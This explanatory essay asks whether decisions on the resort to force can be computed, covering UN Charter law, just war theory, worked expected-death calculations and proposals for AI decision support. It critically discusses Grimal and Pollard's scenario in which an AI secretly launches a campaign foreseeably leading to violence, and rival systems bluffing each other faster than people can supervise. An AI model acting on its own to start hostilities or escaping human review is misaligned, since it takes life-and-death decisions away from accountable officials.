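# Can Decisions on the Resort to Force Be Turned into Computation?

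## What law and ethics require before a state uses force

The resort to force is a state's decision to begin using armed force against another state or group, or to raise the force it already uses to a new level. Conditions on that decision come from international law, chiefly the Charter of the United Nations, and from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when a war can be morally right. Several of these conditions read like questions of fact, such as whether an attack has happened or is about to, whether anything short of force would stop it, and how many people would die with and without the use of force. Software already handles questions of roughly this kind in medicine and in criminal courts, where some judges consult programs that estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Lawyers and philosophers have started to ask how much of the decision to use force software could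 handle.

Artificial intelligence (AI) already plays a part in the work that precedes decisions on the resort to force. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, point out that intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse the information leaders rely on. Contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested a tool for predicting Taliban attacks. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), a review of existing systems, describes armed forces developing and using such software in decisions on the use of force. Erskine and Miller think AI will inevitably be used more directly in decisions to go to war, though they concede that this is still speculation. Most scholars and officials who study military AI focus on the choice of targets during a war. Lawyers call the rules for that *in bello*, and the rules on whether a state may use force at all *ad bellum*.

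### The Charter rules and the Caroline formula

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. There are two exceptions. Under Article 42, the Security Council may take military action when it considers measures such as sanctions inadequate. Under Article 51, states keep their "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", but a state must immediately report what it has done to the Council, and its right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Legal scholars who write about AI and the resort to force concentrate on Article 51, under which a single government has to judge its own case, often quickly.

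An *armed attack* is a use of force grave enough to give the victim the right to use force in self-defence. The UN Charter does not define the term. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, looked to the scale and effects of the force in its 1986 judgment in a case between Nicaragua and the United States. A small incident may therefore be unlawful without giving the victim the right to respond with force. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, notes that the United States rejects this distinction and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

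Whether a state may use force in self-defence also depends on timing. While an attack is under way, nobody disputes that the victim may fight back. Once the attack has ended and no other is in prospect, an armed response counts as a reprisal, which the law forbids. If the attack was part of a campaign, however, the victim may act to prevent the next one. Attacks that have not begun are a harder case. An attack is *imminent* if it is close in time, and several scholars accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. Roscini, who regards even this as unsettled, would require that the attack be unavoidable and so near that no time remains for anything but force. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) report in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* that some lawyers are more permissive and would let a state act in the "last feasible window of opportunity",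 particularly against cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction. Roscini finds that neither the Charter nor the general practice of states supports a right of self-defence against an attack that is merely possible.

The classic wording of the limits on self-defence comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*, which had been carrying volunteers and supplies to rebels fighting British colonial rule in Upper Canada. In December 1837, Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States at night, drove the crew off the boat and set it on fire. In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, that only a necessity of self-defence could justify such an act, and that this necessity had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, the force must involve "nothing unreasonable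 or excessive". Deeks and colleagues quote the formula from Webster's August 1842 letter to the British envoy Lord Ashburton.

Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Article 51 does not list these conditions, but they bind states through customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe they are legally obliged to. Webster's formula describes a moment too short for deliberation, which is when a fast automatic system is most useful but also when people have the least chance to check it.

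*Necessity* means that no reasonably available alternative to force, such as negotiation or sanctions, would stop the attack. *Ad bellum proportionality* means that the use of force as a whole must not be excessive, but lawyers disagree about what to compare it with. Some compare it with the attack suffered, which is the quantitative reading. Most scholars prefer the purposive reading, often called teleological, and compare it with what defence requires. If raiders from a camp of two hundred fighters kill three border guards and plan to come back, an air strike that kills everyone in the camp looks excessive on the quantitative reading, but it may be proportionate on the purposive reading if nothing smaller would stop the raids. International judges have given some support to each reading.

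The choice between these readings of proportionality would matter to a programmer. The quantitative reading compares one amount of damage with another, which is at least close to arithmetic. On the other reading, someone has to estimate how much force a defence requires, because nobody can observe it, and then say how much harm to others that defence can justify. Roscini doubts that proportionality can be written into code, but accepts that the quantitative reading makes this less difficult.

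### The moral list

Just war theory covers much of the same ground and in some respects requires more. On the usual list, a state needs a just cause, a competent authority to declare the war and a right intention, and the war must be a last resort, proportionate, and likely enough to succeed. According to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state must meet "each and every one" of six such requirements. Computing a single total score would therefore misrepresent the theory, because a high score on one condition cannot make up for failure on another. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka gives the example of a war that has the best overall outcome but is still wrong because it has no just cause.

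A *just cause* is one of the few wrongs, such as aggression or genocide, that can justify war. The other three conditions that matter here concern consequences. *Last resort* permits force only when no acceptable alternative remains. The Oxford Handbook chapter *Last Resort and Proportionality* defines it as the requirement that war be the least evil means of resistance, so a state must compare its options but need not try all the others first. *Proportionality*, in its moral form, rules out a war whose destruction is excessive relative to the good it does. *Reasonable prospect of success* rules out starting a war that is unlikely to achieve its just aim, since the destruction would serve no purpose.

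This list differs from the law at the start, on what can justify force. Seth Lazar reports in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "War" that traditional theorists permit states to fight to defend themselves, to defend other states, and to avert "crimes that shock the moral conscience of mankind", in Michael Walzer's phrase. The Charter contains no separate exception for atrocities. The Security Council can authorise force to stop them, but lawyers still disagree about whether states may intervene without the Council.

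Law and ethics also differ over which benefits may count in a war's favour. Roberto Ago, who reported on state responsibility for the UN's International Law Commission, limited the object of self-defence to "repelling an attack and preventing it from succeeding, and nothing else", which excludes punishment and broad deterrence. Hurka also counts "conditional" just causes, such as forcibly disarming an aggressor, deterring future ones and ending oppression too mild to justify a war by itself. These aims cannot justify starting a war, but they strengthen the case for one once an independent just cause exists. One of his examples is the Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain fought to recover thinly populated islands from Argentina. He suggests that the islands alone may not have outweighed the war's harms, and that the value of resisting aggression everywhere may have done more to make the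 war proportionate. A program that counted deterrence in Britain's favour would follow Hurka's ethics but misapply the law as Ago stated it.

Neither Article 51 nor the customary rules as Roscini sets them out contain a separate test of success, so a victim state does not have to show that it will probably win. A small country invaded by a large one may lawfully fight a losing war, though under the moral criteria its leaders would have to ask what the fight could achieve.

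Writers on each side also disagree about how the conditions fit together. Hurka treats proportionality as basic. On his account, a hopeless war is a disproportionate one, and last resort means comparing war's balance of benefits and harms with that of every alternative. The lawyer David Kretzmer, whom Roscini cites, instead treats legal proportionality as purely a question of whether the force was necessary. A machine would therefore have to calculate the balance of good over harm for each option on Hurka's account, but whether any lesser force would have been enough on Kretzmer's.

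### Two rules called proportionality

Two different rules are called proportionality. The *in bello* rule, which much military software bears on, governs particular attacks during a war. Commanders may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The *ad bellum* rule covers the defensive campaign as a whole, and under it harm to soldiers, third states and the environment also counts.

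In the Falklands War, a British raid on an isolated barracks on the Argentine mainland might have harmed no civilians and so easily passed the in bello test. It could still have failed the ad bellum test, because defence against Argentina's seizure of the islands did not obviously require attacking the mainland. Britain generally did not attack military targets there.

A program that estimates civilian deaths from a single strike supplies only one part of the ad bellum judgement. Deeks and colleagues think that weighing the overall harm against the aims of the defence is harder than estimating the damage from a strike, but similar in nature, and that an effective solution may be only a matter of time. Whether the two problems are similar depends on what we expect the machine to do.

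### What it could mean to compute the decision

Hurka imagines a war to remove a brutal dictator. The war will kill 10,000 of the country's civilians, but the dictator will kill 100,000 if he stays in power. Hurka writes that the relevant fact about the war is the net saving of 90,000 lives. The subtraction is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is in arriving at the two figures.

Somebody first has to *measure* the harms, which includes deciding which ones count. Deaths clearly do. Hurka thinks damage to the world's economy does too, but not the sadness of an aggressor's citizens at their defeat. Somebody also has to *predict*, since both figures concern the future, and one concerns a future that the war is meant to prevent. Then somebody has to *weigh* the results. This task is easy to miss in the example because both sides of the comparison are civilian lives. If the 10,000 civilians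 were conscripts, or if the war saved a nation's independence instead of lives, somebody would have to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other before subtracting.

The law of self-defence leans heavily on prediction. Roscini lists what a government has to judge in advance:

- whether an attack is imminent enough
- whether an attack that has stopped will recur
- how likely non-forcible means are to succeed
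- whether Security Council measures will keep the peace
- whether the planned response will be adequate to repel the attack
- whether its effects will be excessive

All but the last of these are mainly forecasts, and even the last depends on one. But a forecast alone does not settle any of them. If a model estimates a 70 per cent chance of an attack this week, a person still has to judge whether that is "imminent enough", and so how much risk a state must bear before it may kill people to reduce it.

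"Machine" is also a loose word. At its simplest it is an explicit formula, a rule that people write out in full before they use it. Hurka's account of the moral conditions comes close to one. Let B(x) stand for the relevant benefits of an option x, and H(x) for its relevant harms, each measured against what would happen otherwise. The net effect of the option is

N(x) = B(x) − H(x)

A war w is proportionate if its net benefit, N(w), is sufficiently far above zero, and it is a last resort if N(w) is greater than N(a) for every relevant alternative a. Hurka would give extra weight to harms that the war directly causes and would exclude whole classes of benefit, so calculating N(w) requires moral choices about what to count and how to weigh it. Such a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, and anyone can inspect it, but it is hard to write. Deeks and colleagues point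 out that a programmer would have to turn "contested and malleable concepts" such as necessity into strict yes-or-no branches, and that states disagree about what those concepts mean.

A statistical model derives its rule from records of past cases by finding which features tended to go with which outcome. Because it relies on correlation, it can forecast well without identifying a cause. Roscini suggests that a model like those American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending might estimate whether a state that has halted its attack will resume it.

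Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to produce text by having it predict what comes next in a vast body of writing. An official could give it an intelligence summary and ask in plain English whether force is a last resort, without anyone having to define "last resort" in code. But the answer may only resemble answers that apply the term's legal meaning correctly. Erskine and Miller argue that such systems generate probable text and do not seek truth, and that leaders who mistake fluent argument for deliberation will defer to it too easily. Their argument describes how the text is produced, but only testing can show how good the advice is.

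Lawyers also sort these systems by the type of output they produce. Descriptive output organises information, as a map of an opponent's troop positions does. Predictive output gives the probability of future events. Prescriptive output recommends a course of action. Deeks and colleagues imagine an algorithm that advises a state to hit a particular command centre rather than a missile installation, because that would stop an attack most effectively. No system can rank options without a standard of better and worse, so a recommendation always involves some weighing, even if nobody has written the weights down. A government that wants machines only to measure and predict should therefore be wary of any system that ranks options.

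### Who pulls the trigger

In *automated self-defence*, a system detects an attack and responds with force without a person's approval. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, borrows an illustration from a New York Times blog. Estonian and Russian patrols, each with an armed robot, converge on a border. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and in less than a second both robots open fire on the soldiers. A dozen people are killed or injured without anyone in either government having decided to use force.

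Existing automatic defences, such as Israel's Iron Dome, are mostly designed to intercept incoming attacks. Deeks and colleagues think machine learning could extend automation to counter-attacks, most readily in cyber operations, where people may be too slow to take part. Programmers would in effect have to apply Article 51 in advance to attacks they had never seen. They would have to make the system distinguish an armed attack from a lesser violation, choose a matching response, and keep that response necessary and proportionate.

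A *decision-support system* describes, predicts or recommends, and a person decides. Deeks and colleagues call this use "far less radical" than letting a machine decide. The difference can shrink in practice when an official has seconds to respond and is prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong.

Writers take three positions on whether machines should compute the decision to use force. Some would let the machine work out the answer. Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard come close to this view, since according to Roscini they argue that a state should be free to strike first if a system has considered every move and knows every outcome. Others would have machines advise and people decide. Among them is Karina Vold, who, as Erskine and Miller summarise her, expects such systems to narrow the options and offset commanders' fatigue.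 A third group would not have the decision calculated at all, for reasons like Neil Renic's. He argues that leaders who rely on these systems fail to develop the moral and political wisdom that a decision on war demands.

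## The case for letting a machine work out the answer

The case for calculation starts with the errors of the people who now make the decision. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, opposes using AI for this decision but accepts that belligerents have always overestimated their chance of victory and underestimated the cost. He finds this error in defensive wars and humanitarian interventions as well as in wars of aggression. Revenge, fear and frustration have also driven states into wars that a sober estimate would not have supported. Software does not have these emotions and is not under social pressure to agree with ministers.

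A list of disastrous wars is weak evidence by itself, because nobody keeps a matching list of the wars that leaders sensibly avoided. Experts can also underestimate a victim's chances. In February 2022 Russian and Western analysts widely predicted that Russia would quickly overwhelm Ukraine, and a government that believed them might have given up. Better evidence comes from asking many officials many questions and checking their answers.

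### How well officials judge uncertainty

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending advanced military colleges. They made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a statement was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were even more overconfident when forecasting events, though those questions may have been harder.

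Friedman graded each official with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimates and the truth, so a lower score is better. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to every question scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent of officials did worse than 0.250. They could generally tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

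The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the Islamic State group had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110. He suggests that the same habit may contribute to mutual optimism, in which both sides in a dispute expect to win a war.

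Advocates of machines can also cite this survey's finding that 96 per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had made every estimate less certain. A rule that moved each estimate some way towards 50 per cent, without using any information about world affairs, would therefore have improved nearly all of their scores.

The survey measured quick intuitions, however, and officials put more work into real decisions. An earlier study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which Friedman cites, found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. Officials in the survey also did better with brief training. Those who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not. That supports training people as much as replacing them, although even the trained group did worse than a person who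 answers "50 per cent" every time. The survey did not test whether a machine would forecast wars any better.

### Writing the estimate down

Leaders have to estimate consequences because some of the conditions for a just war depend on them. Renic grants that two of these conditions, a reasonable prospect of success and a similar one about the risk that a limited strike will escalate, seem better suited to probabilistic reasoning than anything else in just war theory. The argument is that since someone has to make these estimates anyway, it is better to make them explicitly.

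The US judge Richard Posner took this view in *Posner [Chicago]: Preventive War* (2004), long before anyone proposed giving the job to AI. He held that a rational decision to go to war compares the costs and benefits "to the nation", and that imminence should not be an absolute condition. In his worked example, which appears in a critical reply by the sociologist Kieran Healy, an adversary has a 0.5 chance of attacking later. The attack would cost the victim 100, so its expected cost is 50. Extra defences costing 15 would reduce the expected cost to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike today would cost 5 and remove the threat. Since 5 is less than 35, Posner concluded that the strike is justified. He offered Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936 as a historical case. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Sykes modelled the use of force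 against "rogue" states and argued that the law might properly allow pre-emption under certain conditions.

Healy (2004), in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold*, made fun of the example because Richard Posner had invented every number in it. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the quantities that mattered included the chances that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and that he could deliver them to the United States. Healy put both at roughly zero, but only with hindsight. He concluded that the language of costs and benefits was rhetoric that looked like calculation. Posner conceded that the likelihood and size of a future attack are hard to gauge.

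Iraq can also support the case for calculation. According to Friedman, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading, and assumed that US forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards. If they had written down a probability for that assumption, it might have been wrong, but it would have been harder to hide than a hunch, because a sceptical colleague could have disputed a definite number and historians could have checked it.

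An explicit rule can also be checked by applying it from the enemy's side. Richard Posner's rule does badly on this check, because if two rivals each count only their own nation's losses, the same calculation can favour a strike by both. Chris Bertram, commenting on Healy's post, passed on a related argument from the philosopher David Rodin that a state planning preventive war is preparing to attack others and so, by its own doctrine, gives them grounds to attack it first. Advocates of calculation can accept this criticism, since the flaw is in one particular rule and was found because Posner had stated the rule openly.

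### Grimal and Pollard's test

Grimal and Pollard (2022) go further in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity* and would give the decision itself to a machine. The two lawyers define an embodied AI as an advanced robot combined with a sophisticated AI system, but their argument depends on the system's forecasts and hardly at all on its body. They want the law to let such a system authorise *pre-emptive* self-defence, by which they mean action against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. They acknowledge that most lawyers consider this unlawful, but argue that the present law makes states wait too long. Once nuclear missiles are in the air, a state may have nothing left to defend, and firing back is then closer to revenge than to defence.

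Their test has three phases. First, the machine must verify that a threat breaches Article 2(4) and presents a "clear and present danger", and that the state making it will have both the means and the will to carry it out. It must also find that the attack will be grave enough to count as an armed attack.

The second phase applies the necessity test to the date of the predicted attack. Suppose that in 2021 a machine predicts an attack in 2029. If the machine assesses whether force is the last resort in 2021, the answer will almost certainly be no, since eight years remain for other measures. Grimal and Pollard would have it assess whether force will be the last resort in 2029. They think it could do this because it would have calculated every move and countermove in between, much as a chess engine works through a game from the opening to the endgame. The obvious objection is that a state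 should use those eight years to look for alternatives.

In the third phase the machine assesses the target. It may authorise action only against military objectives and within the law of war's limit on civilian harm, and Grimal and Pollard would apply both rules even where no armed conflict exists. They also require the machine to consider the aftermath, including harm to the local population and whether essential infrastructure can be rebuilt. No law obliges a state to do this before defending itself, but they add the requirement to compensate for letting the state act so early.

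They mainly have propaganda in mind. In what they call "self-defence by proxy", a state spreads true or false information so that other people use force against its adversary, for example by rising up against their own government. They regard this as a lesser evil than a bombing campaign. They only briefly raise the question of whether the machine should also be able to order direct force, so their detailed argument supports something narrower than a computer that launches air strikes.

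### Europa and Hegemone

Grimal and Pollard try the test on two imaginary nuclear powers. Europa is an island, and Hegemone, its old adversary, lies about 5,000 miles away. Hegemone has spent fifteen years building up its forces, and its leaders have said that the world would be "best rid of" Europa. Recently Europa has suffered a growing number of cyber attacks, some on military sites, and has solid intelligence that Hegemone is responsible. Hegemone is also massing troops on Ganymede, a small island thirty miles from Europa, in what it calls a training exercise.

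Grimal and Pollard work through the case four times. In the first version, Europa may not use force under existing law, because it has suffered no armed attack and does not know when or where one might come. In the second, Europa uses ordinary influence operations. It might remind the people of Ganymede of their historical ties, or encourage Thebe, a neighbour of Hegemone, to reclaim some disputed territory while Hegemone's army is elsewhere. Grimal and Pollard think the law on the use of force would probably not cover this, since any violence would be too remote from the message.

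In the third version, Europa has an embodied AI that monitors Hegemone. The system calculates that an attack is now inevitable unless Europa acts, and it secretly begins a campaign that will foreseeably lead to violence against Hegemone's forces. Grimal and Pollard would permit this if the action passes all three phases. The fourth version concerns direct force. Here they discuss Oko, the Soviet early-warning system that wrongly reported five incoming American missiles in the 1980s, and the duty officer who trusted his instinct over the system. They reply that nobody should judge future machines by past ones.

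The scenario shows how the test would work, but not that any machine could pass it. In the third version, Grimal and Pollard stipulate that the system has correctly verified the threat, which in a real crisis is the main thing in dispute. They concede that nobody can now predict every outcome with complete accuracy, and that present systems are "some way off" the reliability their test requires. They also concede that chess has a small board and fixed rules, while the world may contain an infinite number of variables. The comparison with chess is even weaker than they concede, because chess engines play superbly without calculating every possible game.

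One suggestion is that a machine might be unable to predict *the* future but could one day predict *all possible* futures. That would not be enough to justify force, because Hegemone attacks in some of those futures and its troops go home in others. The machine would still have to estimate how likely each future is.

Two further admissions weaken the general case for calculation. Grimal and Pollard accept that as neural networks become more complex, people may find it harder to tell how a system reached its answer, but they expect people to come to rely on its predictions anyway. A government that did so could no longer check the reasoning, and being able to check it is one of the best arguments for a written formula. They also consider the case where Hegemone has such a system too. The two systems might then bluff each other faster than any person could supervise, and each would be forecasting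 an opponent whose actions were meant to mislead it.

### A worked example in expected deaths

If certainty is impossible, the calculating view has to use probabilities. *Expected deaths* are the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome, then added together. In an invented case, a government believes there is a 30 per cent chance that a hostile group will carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. A strike on the group would kill 500 people and cut the chance of the attack to 10 per cent. It would also have a probability p of starting a wider war that kills a further 50,000.

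Expected deaths without the strike = 0.30 × 10,000 = 3,000

Expected deaths with the strike = 500 + (0.10 × 10,000) + (p × 50,000) = 1,500 + 50,000p

The strike leads to fewer expected deaths only if 1,500 + 50,000p is less than 3,000, that is, if p is below 3 per cent.

| Chance of a wider war (p) | Expected deaths with the strike | Compared with no strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 1,500 fewer |
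| 2% | 2,500 | 500 fewer |
| 3% | 3,000 | the same |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1,000 more |

Two ministers who agree about everything else but put p at 2 and 5 per cent should reach opposite conclusions, and they can see from the calculation exactly where they disagree. In ordinary conversation, both might call a wider war a "remote chance". In Friedman's survey, statements that officials described in those words were true 12 per cent of the time. A figure drawn from survey questions cannot stand in for the probability of a war, and it is doubtful whether anyone can estimate p this finely. But if p really were 12 per cent, the expected death toll from the strike would be 7,500.

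The threshold also depends on the other inputs. If the original chance of attack is 20 per cent instead of 30, p has to be below 1 per cent. If that chance is 15 per cent, the strike saves nobody even with no risk of a wider war. A government that exaggerates the threat can therefore get the answer it wants even if its arithmetic is correct.

The example compares only two options. Suppose negotiations would kill nobody and reduce the chance of attack to 24 per cent. Expected deaths would then be 2,400, fewer than from the strike at p = 2 per cent. Waiting also has value. One commenter on Healy's post pointed out that nobody can undo the start of a war, so starting one now gives up the chance to start it later on better terms. A state that waits may also learn that no attack is coming.

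Each death counts equally in this sum, whoever dies and whoever does the killing, though not everyone would accept that. A government that followed Richard Posner and counted only its own people would leave out the 500 if they were foreigners. If half the dead in a wider war were also foreigners, that government would accept the strike at any p below 8 per cent.

The sum also leaves out rights. The strike is certain to kill 500 people, while the attack it is meant to prevent had only a three in ten chance of happening. Any of the 500 who had no part in the plan could object that the state had no right to kill them to improve the average outcome. A programmer could respond as Hurka would, by giving extra weight to deaths that the strike directly causes. Counting each of the 500 twice lowers the threshold for p from 3 to 2 per cent, but the arithmetic doesn't show that two is the right weight.

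Sovereignty is even harder to include, because a programmer would have to decide how many deaths are equivalent to violating a border. The law contains no such trade-off. On Roscini's reading, the strike would be unlawful even if p were zero, because the attack is merely possible.

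## The case for machine advice and human decision

A government can calculate an expected death toll without acting on the result. On the middle view, machines should help people make and test the estimates behind this calculation and look for options it leaves out. People should then decide how much weight to give the estimates and whether to use force. A minister who estimated a 2 per cent chance of a wider war might revise that figure after watching a simulated opponent respond to a proposed strike, or might have a good reason to keep it.

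Officials and commentators often take this position on nuclear weapons. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI would improve nuclear decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", as TechSpot reported. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

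### What Deeks, Lubell and Murray propose

Deeks and colleagues expect states to use machine learning to estimate how likely an adversary's preparations are to lead to an attack and how serious that attack would be. A state could also use it to compare the damage it would suffer if it waited and was attacked, the damage it would cause if it struck when no attack was coming, and the damage the enemy would do in retaliation. Health officials routinely weigh false alarms against missed cases in this way. Deeks and colleagues doubt that senior political and military officials are as careful before using force, so part of the benefit would come from making them make this comparison.

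They cite a study by Elena Labzina and Mark Nieman as a sign that early warning might work. The study used machine learning to identify changes in authoritarian regimes' news coverage in the lead-up to armed conflict. Foreseeing a particular attack is much harder, partly because there are few past attacks to learn from.

Once a state has been attacked, or believes it is about to be, software might help it work out whether anything short of force would be enough and how large a response it needs. One algorithm might indicate that force is necessary while another predicts the effects of using it. Simulations could also improve war games, in which officials now play the adversary. Deeks and colleagues compare these simulations to programs for the board game Go, which improve by playing against themselves, but the comparison has the same weakness as Grimal and Pollard's comparison with chess.

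They make one exception to human decision, for cyber attacks too fast for people to counter. An automatic system should then do only what is needed to halt the attack until a person can assess the situation. Political and military leaders should decide on anything further. The system should also alert people if its exchanges with another system start to escalate rapidly. They have in mind the 2010 stock market crash, when automatic trading programs reacted to one another.

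For systems that only advise, they recommend several safeguards:

- Developers should work closely with international lawyers.
- The state should decide in advance how many false alarms and missed attacks it can accept.
- Programmers might give priority to intelligence sources known to be reliable.
- Users should know how accurate the system is and where it fails, and should have training in resisting undue deference to it.
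- The state should test the system before using it and supervise it afterwards.

These measures deal better with honest error than with two other problems that Deeks and colleagues raise. A state quick to use force would probably train its system on different historical examples from a more cautious state, and its leaders might then mistake their own assumptions for a second opinion. An adversary could also deceive the system with forged videos, fake communications and automated social media accounts to provoke the state into attacking a third country. In a policy brief collected by Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Deeks recommends strong security against data tampering. She adds that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so states should hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people.

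### Help in the war room

The philosopher Karina Vold starts from the limits of human decision-makers. In *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming* (2024), she argues that AI can improve their memory, planning and ability to model other minds, but warns them against relying on it too much. She has since described three ways AI could help senior commanders, who tell political leaders what force could achieve and what the consequences might be.

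Machine advice could first help commanders compare options. A US Army handbook from 2023 allows a commander who is extremely short of time to have the staff develop only one course of action, often chosen by intuition. Vold suggests that software could instead compare many courses of action, using data on terrain, weather, both sides' forces and nearby civilians, and give a ranked list to the commander, who would still make the choice.

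She also thinks AI could help commanders picture the situation. Anyone planning an operation works from a simplified mental model, and software could produce diagrams that highlight the most important relationships.

Vold's third suggestion concerns fatigue and emotion. When George W. Bush's senior advisers met in the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001, they reportedly had "eyes puffy from lack of sleep". A watch or ring that tracks heart rate and sleep might warn advisers that they are in no state to judge well, and software might detect signs of stress in their writing. Vold thinks the use of such devices should be voluntary, because requiring it could amount to surveillance.

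Vold argues that there are benefits to weigh against the risks, but does not claim that the benefits are greater. Her ranked list is also limited because a system trained on army manuals and maps will rank only ways of using force. Judging whether force is necessary and a last resort requires comparing it with negotiation, sanctions and waiting. Users shown five well-presented operations could more easily forget that the state need not carry out any of them. To help with the decision to go to war, the software would also have to cover non-military options, and its users would have to know enough to notice what was missing.

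Jenny Davis, a sociologist who contributed to Erskine's report, therefore wants senior officers and intelligence specialists at the centre of the decision. They would have basic technical training, but she thinks mainly technical skills are inadequate for this role. She would also prohibit automated decisions to resort to force, which leaves less room for automatic cyber counter-attacks than Deeks and colleagues allow.

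### Understanding an adversary in a nuclear crisis

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argued in 2024 that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis understand their opponents. They want leaders to have *security dilemma sensibility*, an openness to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and that one's own actions helped cause that fear. In their brief for Erskine's report, they suggest that AI could help by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts overlook. For example, a system might set out the defensive explanations for a missile deployment alongside the aggressive ones.

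The idea that machines should advise and humans should decide has been tested in thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. Hindsight makes it easier to say what advice would have been useful, but it is harder to show that a machine would have given that advice at the time. A system could just as well have argued persuasively that the other side was about to attack.

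Wheeler and Holmes want AI to complement human judgement. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a press summary of their work, they value AI's unemotional perspective but point out that it cannot experience fear or trust. Leaders often build trust by meeting in person, and Wheeler and Holmes worry that relying too heavily on data would make diplomacy less personal.

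*Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (Johnson, 2026) suggests that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will treat the same machine advice very differently from inflexible leaders who follow a doctrine. If so, inflexible leaders may be the least willing to consider another interpretation of an adversary's behaviour, even though they need it most.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that AI should map the ways events could unfold rather than predict who will use nuclear weapons or how a war will end. Separate models might cover escalation, military effectiveness, the adversary's perceptions and ways to end the war. Together they could examine millions of scenarios, while a human staff examines a handful. This approach does not need the near-perfect foresight that Grimal and Pollard's test requires.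 But somebody still has to judge which scenarios are likely enough to present, because no minister can read a million of them.

### Roscini's tasks for AI in self-defence

Roscini links the possible uses of AI to the legal conditions for self-defence. The table pairs some of his suggestions with the judgement each would leave to a person.

| Question | What software could do | What a person would still have to judge |
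|---|---|---|
| Will an attack happen, or happen again? | Forecast it from past conflicts, intelligence, diplomatic messages and military capabilities | How much risk justifies using force |
| Would anything short of force work? | Simulate the effects of different decisions to find alternatives | Which alternatives the state can reasonably be expected to try |
| How much harm would the response do? | Predict deaths, damage to infrastructure and harm to the environment | Whether that harm is excessive for the defensive purpose |

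Damage estimates are the easiest of these to check. After a strike, analysts can use satellite images and drone footage to compare the actual damage with the forecast. They cannot check the search for alternatives in the same way, because once a state has used force, nobody can observe whether negotiation would have worked.

Roscini argues that AI could also raise the standard of care expected of a state by making more information available. A state has to assess necessity and proportionality using all the information reasonably available when it responds. Suppose a state bombs a port to stop an attack after its officials spend an hour looking for alternatives and find none. Their search might be reasonable. But if the state had reliable software that could have shown within the hour that cutting off the attacker's fuel would be enough, failing to use it would look careless.

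A government that buys such a system to make force easier to justify might therefore have to justify more than it did before. The same reasoning could deter some governments from buying one, and rich states would probably have to meet a higher standard than poor ones. The reasoning also depends on the software being good, since a state is hardly careless if it ignores forecasts that are usually wrong. In her brief for Erskine's report, Deeks urges governments to consider stating publicly what standard of care they think the law requires.

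### Conditions for leaving the decision to people

A person can make a real decision only if the system shows its grounds. Roscini objects to a machine that reports only a 90 per cent chance of attack, as do Deeks and colleagues, who would want it to show, for example, that the figure rests on satellite images of troop movements, the stockpiling of weapons and the other state's past behaviour. An official who has learned from a diplomat that the troops are on a routine exercise could then give the images less weight. With only the percentage, she could accept or reject it but not correct it. However, a language model can write plausible grounds for almost any figure, whether or not it used them to reach that figure, so officials need to be able to check the stated grounds against the evidence.

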